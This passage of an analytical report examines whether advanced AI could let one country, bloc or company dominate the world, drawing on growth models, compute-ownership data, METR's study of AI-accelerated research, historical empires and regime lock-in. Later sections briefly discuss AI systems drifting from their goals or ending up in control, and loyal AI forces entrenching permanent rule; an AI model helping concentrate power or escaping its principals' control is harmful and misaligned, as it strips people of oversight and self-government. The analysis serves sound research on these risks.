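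Davidson doubts this would always stop them. Plotters often stage coups even though they know others may later overthrow them. The members of a bloc might also use AI to make a binding promise never to split, or they might share an ideology, such as a belief in democracy, that gives no smaller group a reason to leave. A single country would not face the problem in the same way, because its government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the last two replies the most convincing.

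The reply about government is also the most worrying for political bargaining. A government strong enough to stop any part of its economy from breaking away would already have a great deal of power over its citizens. The fear of later splits would therefore do least to restrain the states that have the least need to bargain with their citizens.

### Resources in space

A country might also get ahead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could collect the rest, and had enough raw materials to use it, might increase its output a billionfold.

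Claiming resources in space doesn't by itself turn a modest lead into domination. If every country claimed space in proportion to its output, one with 60% of the world economy would get 60% of the solar system and would still have to bargain with the others. It would pull further ahead only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

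Even dividing the solar system in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output. Technology will eventually stop improving, and if nothing else has changed, the other countries will catch up. But if the leading country claims 90% of the solar system while it is ahead, it keeps that share after they do.

Other countries would have strong reason to resist if they expected the leader to use those resources against them. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them by credibly committing to respect their territory. Countries whose people had diminishing preferences might also give up their claims for little in return, as in the bargain over the galaxies described earlier. The leader could then acquire an overwhelming share without taking anything its neighbours valued highly at the time.

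### Could a company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps because it was the first to automate its research. It might protect this lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. For a while, it would control nearly all of the world's high-quality mental work.

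The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. Instead, the company would have to acquire machines that could build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months.

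The outcome depends heavily on how fast the machines double. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI they would double about once a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else's capital grew. Davidson later added that faster doubling is more plausible if the company's AI has already gone through an intelligence explosion and is well beyond AGI.

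The first trillion dollars is also a long way off. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI). At that rate, it would need 25 years to spend $1 trillion. If its spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $1 trillion a year in a little over two years, but investors would have to provide most of the money, and chips in data centres can't build factories by themselves.

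A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse sales that would help competitors. But the company would have to keep its monopoly under a government that has an army and courts and could see it gaining the industrial capacity to make weapons. Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the rest. A company working with its government would face fewer obstacles but would have to bargain with that government.

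### How a few months could become decisive

The importance of a lead measured in months depends on how fast technology is improving. If a leader's technology doubles in power every T months and a rival is L months behind, the leader's technology is 2^(L/T) times as powerful as the rival's. With a six-month lead, it is about 1.4 times as powerful if technology doubles every year, but 64 times as powerful if it doubles every month. Diffusion would therefore keep rivals close only if the rival's delay shrank as progress sped up.

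The delay before rivals match the leading company's AI might well get longer. If AI systems did nearly all of a company's research, few people would know its secrets, and foreign spies would have few people to recruit. On the other hand, an intelligence explosion might run out of improvements possible through software alone. If it then took many years to build robots and factories, rivals could get equally good AI while there was still time to catch up.

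The strongest recent evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

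METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

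Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress would require AI to far more than double researchers' productivity. Models improve because developers use more computing power in training and because they find better algorithms. If each used to provide half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

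Finding better algorithms takes both work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of their product, so with no extra computing power, three times the progress requires nine times the work. Cotra also considers the case where algorithms have to improve only twice as fast, which requires four times the work. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner when progress is fast, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

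If better AI keeps increasing this speed-up, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain. She works at METR but did not see the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report.

This evidence suggests that an intelligence explosion is more likely, but it doesn't show that one company would outgrow the rest. If AI speeds up research equally at several companies, none of them gains time on the others, though each month of lead becomes more valuable. METR examined only Anthropic, so it could not compare Anthropic's speed-up with its competitors'.

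### Reasons to expect slower change

Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. His earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), defined explosive growth as world economic growth of more than 30% a year and concluded that it was plausible by 2100 but far from certain. Growth that fast has never happened. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, despite the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.

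Even a few tasks that machines couldn't do might limit growth. Suppose a tenth of the work in making a product still takes people as long as before. Even if machines did everything else instantly, the same people could make at most ten times as much. This would limit the leading country too, and would give other countries bargaining power if they had the workers or factories that the leader lacked.

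Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI's economic effects to take decades because organisations take a long time to change how they work, however quickly the technology improves. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology they call normal can still have large effects.

The latest models' performance at office work is some evidence that most of the economy will adopt AI slowly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six of these models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, so slow adoption elsewhere might leave the rest of the economy further behind the AI companies, at least in software.

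Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone could drive rapid progress for long. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he said a software-only explosion would require AI to keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data. He gave such an explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median forecast for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, put the chance of one above 50%.

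Both thought the danger was serious enough to plan for now. Erdil used to be much more sceptical. In April 2025, Patel published an interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu about why AGI was still three decades away. A 10–20% chance within three years is low only compared with Kokotajlo's estimate.

AI may also be better at some parts of research than others. Three AI researchers on a 2026 panel thought AI could plausibly make their colleagues ten times as productive within two years, but still struggled to decide which goals were worth pursuing, according to the journalist Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦). One of them, Charlie O'Neill, gave an example of such a decision: OpenAI chose to train models to predict the next word in huge amounts of text while DeepMind was trying to develop intelligence through games. If progress depends on rare ideas like this one, a company could be far ahead in automated research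 and still lose its lead to someone with a better idea.

### Who leads now

No company has a clear lead in publicly available AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eight days later, Hong reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Google was close behind. Its Gemini 4 Argon had equalled Anthropic's previous Fable model in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

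The leading models also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but did worse than Fable 5.1 at software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, although it came first on their benchmark overall. For now, this points towards several winners, because customers have a reason to use more than one company's models.

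Public scores may hide a larger gap, because companies have stronger models they haven't released. In November 2026 a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008, as Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*. Companies also restrict some models they have announced. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

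If one company used a much better model for its own research and kept it private, outsiders might believe the race was close long after it no longer was. Anthropic has already removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removal is weak evidence of a hidden lead, since every company keeps secrets, but it suggests that Anthropic expects competitors to copy what they can see.

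About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. This concentration is the clearest sign that one country could outgrow the rest, and it makes an American-led bloc look more plausible than a Chinese one.

Ownership within the United States is less concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Google had the most. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world total then, and the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so neither could outgrow the others without the consent of companies such as Google and Microsoft, which build competing models. But the American government can give orders to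 all of these companies. If it took control of their models and data centres, competition among them would do little to protect other countries.

These shares could change quickly. Each year, companies add about 2.5 times as much computing power as they did the year before. If that continues, about 60% of all capacity at any time will be less than a year old, so a company's share will depend more on how many new chips it can buy than on how many it already owns. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Each would still face a rival of similar size.

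AI models and chips are still spreading. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best of these matches the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. That level of capability is enough to be dangerous, since in Epoch AI's tests the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Chips also get past export controls. According to Stewart, trade data suggest that smugglers sent $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

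Developers also copy the leaders through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Zhang reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said open-weight models all write like Claude because so many of them are trained on its outputs.

If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, the leading American companies could slow them by keeping their best systems private. If distillation plays only a small part, Chinese developers would still make progress without access to American models, and their shortage of chips might hold them back more than American secrecy could.

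## What history says about domination, and whether its limits would still hold

Many states have led their rivals in wealth or weapons, but none has ruled the world. The British Empire, the largest in history, held about a quarter of the world's land and people at its peak around 1920, and lost nearly all of this over the next fifty years. States have often dominated single regions, however. Rome, Persia, the Incas and several Chinese dynasties each controlled most of the territory their armies could reach.

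The number of separate powers has also fallen over time. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes small bands, tribes and chiefdoms merging into far fewer political units over the past 12,000 years, though individual large states rose and fell along the way.

The absence of a world ruler so far is weaker evidence against a future one than it seems. Before the telegraph, a government's orders could take months to reach the other side of the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that world government has been technologically feasible too briefly for its absence to be much of a guide to the future. Regional systems are a better test because a ruler could march an army across them and send officials to govern conquered territory.

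### Whether rivals unite against the strongest

According to balance-of-power theory, when one state grows too strong, others form alliances against it or build up their own forces, so no state dominates the rest. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz believed this had happened "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

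Nine scholars looked for the same pattern elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), cover eight cases. These include Assyria's expansion between 900 and 600 BCE, the Greek city-states' dealings with Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before 221 BCE, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. For each case, the scholars asked whether power stayed divided and whether other states at least tried to stop the strongest one by forming alliances or copying its methods.

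Again and again, one state came to dominate. Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why resistance fails. Each threatened state would prefer the others to do the fighting, and some join the stronger side for a share of the spoils. It can also be unclear which state is the main threat, so states that help bring down an old empire may make it easier for a new one to rise. Copying the leader's reforms can be difficult too, because powerful people at home often stand to lose from them.

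Wohlforth and colleagues found that domination was likely when the leading state could govern conquered territory well enough to gain strength from it, and when no new powers could join the contest from outside. Europe stayed divided partly because outsiders kept joining, above all Russia and the United States. A contest for the whole world would have no outsiders. If AI systems could also do the work of governors and tax collectors, a leader in AI would meet both conditions.

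These cases do not show how likely domination is in general. The scholars were testing a claim about every system of states, which a single counterexample would refute, so they did not need a representative sample. They also counted a system as dominated if one state controlled most of it, which is a much weaker condition than one actor needing nobody's consent. Rome qualifies, for example, though it still had to deal with the Parthian Empire and the German tribes.

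Defenders of the theory can argue that it still holds for some kinds of power. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the past five centuries, European states often formed coalitions against a state that threatened to dominate the continent. They rarely did so against the leading sea power, and more often allied with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than their rivals' land. David Blagden replied that many of the leading sea powers were also islands, which may explain the lack of opposing coalitions as much as their navies do, according to the University of Oxford's *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power*.

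A country that gained its lead by selling AI services would look more like a sea power than like Napoleon's France. Other countries might therefore prefer to be its customers and allies, and might resist only once it was too late.

The United States since the Cold War is another difficult case for the theory. *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts that Waltz and others expected rivals to restore the balance soon, while Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American dominance could last. In 2008 the United States spent more on its military than all other countries combined, yet no major alliance had formed against it. China's growth has since narrowed the gap, so a defender of the theory could say that balancing was just slow, but slow balancing would offer little protection against a leader who needed only a few months to achieve dominance.

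In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that divided power is not the normal condition of international politics. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he explains that a weaker theory might survive, in which competition makes states care about their relative strength but doesn't guarantee any particular outcome. On that view, rivals would probably try to stop an AI leader, but they might fail.

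### Why Europe stayed divided after Rome

Centuries of war between rival states left China unified and Europe divided. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares China from 656 to 221 BCE with Europe from 1495 to 1815. In both, would-be conquerors faced hostile alliances, and expansion grew harder because armies weakened as they moved further from home and resentful subjects were expensive to govern. The Chinese state of Qin overcame these obstacles and conquered its last rival in 221 BCE.

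Hui attributes such victories to strategy and administration. A conqueror can bribe or deceive its opponents so that they never unite. It can also raise a national army, tax people directly and choose officials on merit, which makes each conquest easier to hold and use. European kings more often hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold government posts, which raised troops and money quickly but weakened the state.

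In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel compares Europe's history with China's. At its height, the Roman Empire ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's people. No lasting empire has come close to that share since, whereas successive dynasties reunited most of China. Scheidel argues that the kings who followed Rome gradually lost the ability to tax because they paid their warriors in land. Nobles, towns and the Church then acquired power of their own. Most of Europe was also far from the steppe, whose horsemen gave Chinese states a strong reason to unite, and Europe's mountains and seas made conquest harder.

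Power can evidently stay divided for 1,500 years without anyone planning it. But most of the causes Scheidel identifies are difficulties in collecting taxes, controlling nobles and moving armies, and AI could reduce all of them. Geography might still help keep power divided, though its effects are hard to predict. Kaufman and colleagues note that mountains may have kept the Greeks divided but did not stop the Medes from uniting Iran.

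### How Britain lost its industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and its share of world manufacturing rose about twelvefold in 130 years. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated these percentages in 1982:

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
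| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 14.8 |

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods secret by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to America in 1789, and soon had similar machines running in Rhode Island. After the restrictions ended, British firms sold machines abroad and British investors paid for foreign railways, because both were profitable.

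Automated research might close the route Slater used, but AI could also make theft more rewarding. Slater had to rebuild the machines from memory, while someone who stole a trained AI model could run it as soon as they had enough chips.

Britain's rivals also had plenty of time to copy its machines before it pulled far ahead, because its economy rarely grew by more than 2 or 3% a year. So the British case is good evidence about a world in which AI speeds up growth modestly, but much weaker evidence about one in which output doubles every year.

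But a country can impose its will without having most of the world's industry. In 1830, China made about 30% of the world's manufactured goods by Bairoch's estimates, three times as much as Britain. A decade later, Britain sent steam-powered gunboats up China's rivers and forced it to open ports and give up Hong Kong. Britain's technological lead was enough to dictate terms to a much larger economy, though not to govern it.

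### Four years with the only atomic bombs

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own. The monopoly did not give the Americans much bargaining power either. Stalin still blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

One explanation is that the weapons were not yet decisive. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later. The bombs took trained teams a long time to assemble, and few aircraft could carry them. Even if every bomb had reached its target, the Soviet army might still have overrun Western Europe.

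Many American officials also expected the Soviet Union to need until the early or mid-1950s to build an atomic bomb, so they saw less reason to act at once. They didn't know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American bomb project.

Others emphasise restraint. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The American public was tired of war, and the Soviet Union had just been an ally. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until inspections were in place.

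We can't tell from a single case which of these explanations matters most, and they have different implications for AI. If the shortage of bombs was decisive, the case is little reassurance, because a developer can run as many copies of a powerful AI system as its chips allow. If officials misjudged their rival's progress, a future leader with better information might act sooner. If restraint was decisive, much depends on who has the lead. Truman had to answer to voters and Congress, and his advisers were free to object.

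### How small Spanish forces toppled two empires

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec Empire fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. These conquests show that an attacker doesn't need a larger economy or army than its victim.

The Spaniards had steel, horses and ships, but local allies, disease and civil war also helped them. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule joined Cortés in the final siege of the Aztec capital. A smallpox epidemic had already killed many of the defenders, including an emperor. In Peru, the Inca ruler Atahualpa had just won a civil war when Pizarro captured him. The war had broken out after the previous emperor died, probably of disease brought by Europeans. Disease can't be the whole explanation, since it killed Cortés's allies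 too.

The Aztec and Inca empires were both centralised, so whoever seized the central government could use much of the administration under it. The Spaniards took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour and ruled partly through local nobles. Someone with better AI than everyone else might likewise win by backing one side in an existing conflict, then taking over the institutions that side controlled.

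Tlaxcala's experience also shows how bargaining power can disappear. Cortés needed Tlaxcala's warriors while the Aztecs were still fighting, so its leaders could ask for a good deal in return. They won lasting privileges, such as exemptions from some tribute, but once the Aztecs had lost, the Tlaxcalans were subjects of the Spanish crown with no other great power to turn to.

### What ended past domination

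The Qin emperor conquered all his rivals, but his dynasty lasted only 15 years. According to the traditional history, when he died in 210 BCE, two officials forged an order that put a younger son on the throne. Rebellions began the next year, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BCE.

A ruler's death is the limit on power that AI could remove most directly. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except his own and had other gods' names erased from monuments, but after his death the old religion gradually returned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up medical research enough to end ageing, and AI systems themselves don't age. Forethought imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind, so that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was another Stalin.

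It is unclear how much difference this would make by itself. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, since ageing matters most for the few rulers who have already dealt with every other danger.

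Rebellions succeed when a ruler's own supporters join in or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to beat them. Loyal AI soldiers and police would remove the danger that supporters pose to the ruler. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime might be able to deal with everyone else without watching their whole lives, just by stopping them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

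Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without attacking it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost completely given up guns by the time an American fleet arrived in 1853, and it then hurried to rearm. A world government would have no foreign rivals to threaten it or to show its members a better way to live.

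New technology has changed which values and institutions succeed. Farming led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Such upheavals would end if humanity invented every important technology that is possible. They might stop mattering earlier, because an already dominant regime could adopt each invention before rivals used it to catch up.

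Rulers also make mistakes, such as invading Russia or ignoring a famine. Forethought expects advanced AI to make better forecasts and to help societies withstand floods, droughts and disease. Even a ruler who ignored good advice could survive most blunders if the regime kept copies of its AI systems in many places.

Removing one danger to a regime extends its life only a little if others remain. Suppose that the ruler's death, rebellion, foreign rivals, new technology and error each end 2% of regimes a year, so that about 10% fall every year and the average regime lasts ten years. Removing death alone would raise the average to 12.5 years, and removing any four would raise it to 50. The regime could last indefinitely only if all five were removed. Past regimes removed some of these dangers, but AI might remove nearly all of them at once.

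### How a regime might preserve its values

A regime can survive while its aims change, because later rulers interpret old texts to suit themselves and the writers are no longer there to correct them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of cloning, for example. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could preserve values in far more detail than writing can. If it became possible to copy a human mind into a computer, future officials could question a copy of the founder. Otherwise, an AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founder and later give the answers the founder would have given.

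Computers can store this information almost perfectly by keeping several copies and accepting the version that most of them agree on. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error in a particular place, a majority of three is wrong there about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Each extra pair of copies reduces the risk by a large factor, so extreme reliability takes only a few copies. This works only if the errors are independent. Adding copies in the same building would not protect against an earthquake that could destroy them all.

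Under the AI-enforced constitution, the original system would return periodically to check its successors. Forethought compares this to a US Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask what they meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if they could rule out the tampering described earlier.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and let it defend itself. They do not claim that these powers will do so. They note that some lasting institutions could be good, such as one that protected basic rights and left everything else to voters.

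### How short-term control could become permanent

A regime can become permanent in stages. In what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who are fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40.

A regime with a 10% chance of falling in each decade has only about a 35% chance of surviving a century, and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. If it instead halves that risk every decade, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of never falling is about 81%. Most of the risk to the regime then comes in the first few decades, so people who want to prevent permanent rule have to act during that period, while the regime still looks temporary.

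Rulers might have understandable reasons to tighten control at first. Rapid progress in AI could bring new weapons and sudden shifts in power within a single year, and rulers would want protection just to live out their normal lives. Once they had paid for surveillance and loyal security forces, making their control last much longer might cost little more. Finnveden and colleagues add that rulers who did not yet know what they wanted could stabilize society first and settle on their values over centuries.

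Permanence could also arise by chance. If the world has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, the chance that it has entered one is 63% after a thousand years and more than 99% after five thousand. The calculation is the same whether that state is a dictatorship, a federation or extinction.

Forethought expects events this century to settle a substantial part of what the long-run future will be like. It estimates a reduction of about a third in the expected variance of the future's value, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a judgement about many uncertain developments, only one of which is a world dictatorship.

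### Ways in which AI-backed rule could still fail

All of this assumes that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this, but they think a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem. The regime could use systems no more capable than people, spend decades testing them and ban any competitors. The systems' values would only need to be close to the regime's own.

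This reply applies to a regime that is already secure. Someone racing to seize power would have to rely on AI systems that had not been through decades of testing. If those systems had goals different from that person's, Finnveden and colleagues expect that the AI would probably end up in control. Unreliable AI is therefore a reason to doubt that a particular person would rule for ever, but not to expect power to return to the public.

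Even a system that began with the right goals would have to keep learning about the world, and new ideas might alter those goals or how it interpreted its instructions. An AI told to protect "citizens", for example, would have to decide what the word meant once people could copy their minds. Regular resets and supervision by other systems could help. A regime could also put important decisions to a vote among many AI systems with slightly different experience. As with stored data, though, voting removes only independent errors. If the systems all came from the same training process, they might drift in the same direction.

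A regime could avoid most remaining sources of change by banning philosophy, or even all scientific progress. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth because a regime could stagnate in this way. But a regime that stopped scientific progress too early could never leave the planet, which the Sun will eventually make uninhabitable.

Some aims could also conflict. A regime might want to stay in power, obey the public and leave people free to think what they liked. If a new way of communicating led the public to want a different government, the regime would have to give up one of these aims.

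Ruling groups may also split, even if every member is a copy of the same person. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about their own lives, so the copies could end up fighting each other. Stalin, for example, wanted power for himself, and each copy of him would too. Rulers might do better to build AI systems that cared only about the regime. Rulers with different aims could also build systems to enforce a compromise between them, which would make their group harder to break apart.

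Finally, a ruler may give up power. The Roman emperor Diocletian retired voluntarily in 305, and King Juan Carlos of Spain, who inherited Francisco Franco's powers in 1975, helped bring in democracy. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might want to create an institution they could never change. Forethought also accepts that a world dictator might later step down, but thinks many dictators would want to entrench their rule.

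A very long life would give a ruler more opportunities to step down. If a ruler had a 1% chance of stepping down in each decade, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be about 63%. A ruler who chose to make their own beliefs permanent would remove that chance. Even if a ruler steps down, power may not stay dispersed. Diocletian left behind a system of four emperors, and within a few years they and their successors were at war.

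### Whether power could stay divided for good

AI could make the division of power permanent. In a defence-dominant world, holding territory takes much less effort and money than conquering it, so a weak state can survive beside a strong one. Castles and trenches gave defenders such an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defence still had the advantage once there was little left to invent, no new weapon would remove that advantage.

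This would protect the weak in bargaining, because they could refuse a bad deal without losing everything. In Fearon's model, a powerful state might demand all of a weaker neighbour's territory. If an attack had only a 10% chance of success, and fighting cost the neighbour a tenth of the territory's value, the neighbour could expect to keep 80% of that value by fighting. It would therefore reject any deal that left it with less, however large the other state's economy was.

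Forethought thinks that space settlement might produce this kind of world, because distant star systems could be very hard to conquer. Their first owners could keep them, trade them or give them away, and the original division would shape what followed. The division might come soon after an intelligence explosion. Forethought estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

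A permanent balance would preserve whatever inequality existed when it began. If the first to reach a star system could keep it, the country with the best rockets would own most of space. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A fair division would have to come before anyone had settled much territory, since afterwards nobody could force the owners to give it up.

A balance between states would not protect the people inside them either. Two hundred dictators, each safe behind strong defences, could ignore their subjects and trade with one another indefinitely. Those defences would also make it harder for foreigners to stop a massacre or shelter a resistance movement. Defence-dominance makes moral trade more secure between rulers, but not necessarily among everyone else.

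### How much weight history can bear

Single powers have often dominated regions but never the whole world, and their dominance has seldom lasted more than a few centuries. This history is reassuring if an AI-backed government would resemble past empires, nearly all of which fell, but less so if it needed no human soldiers, officials or heirs, because no government has yet done without them.

History is better evidence of how states behave than of how long they last. AI probably won't stop governments from being tempted to leave the fighting to others, trade with a dangerous leader or accept a bribe. Companies will still want to sell what they have invented. But the lifespans of past regimes depended on rulers ageing and armies disobeying, so they are a poor guide to how long a regime would last without either.

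People who expect change to continue because it always has make a similar mistake. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't rule out later stability, but it can't show that history works this way.

Suppose someone thinks one power has a 2% chance of dominating the world this century if the old limits still hold, and a 20% chance if AI removes them. If they think AI is as likely as not to remove those limits, their overall estimate is 11%, and 10 of those 11 percentage points come from the case where it does. More research on Rome or Qin would mostly refine the remaining 1 point. To improve the estimate much, they would need to know whether AI systems keep their goals over long periods, how quickly rivals copy one another, and whether new weapons favour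 attack or defence.

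## Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

A householder and an insurer can make a deal that benefits them both, but only while neither knows whether the house will burn down. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse argues that rival powers in AI are in a similar position. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them would win a decisive strategic advantage, both could gain by agreeing to share what AI makes possible. Once one of them has won, it no longer needs to insure itself against losing.

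### What a certain half is worth

Suppose that without a deal, one of the two countries will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1, and each is equally likely to win. Forethought assumes that both countries value going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so the value of r units can be written as log₁₀(r). Winning is then worth 4 and losing is worth 0. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would guarantee each country 5,000 units, fifty times as many.

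The two countries together need only 200 guaranteed units to be as well off as if they raced, so a deal creates a gain of 9,800 for them to divide. More generally, a country with a chance p of winning will accept no less than 10^(4p) units, and the gain from a deal is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Gain from a deal | Division under Nash's rule |
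|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 and 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 8,850 and 1,150 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 9,380 and 620 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9,850 and 150 |

An equal split is acceptable to both sides as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. The two sides can therefore be quite overconfident and still reach a deal. If both governments were 90% sure of winning, at least one would be badly wrong, but each would insist on only 3,981 units, so they could still agree on 5,000 each.

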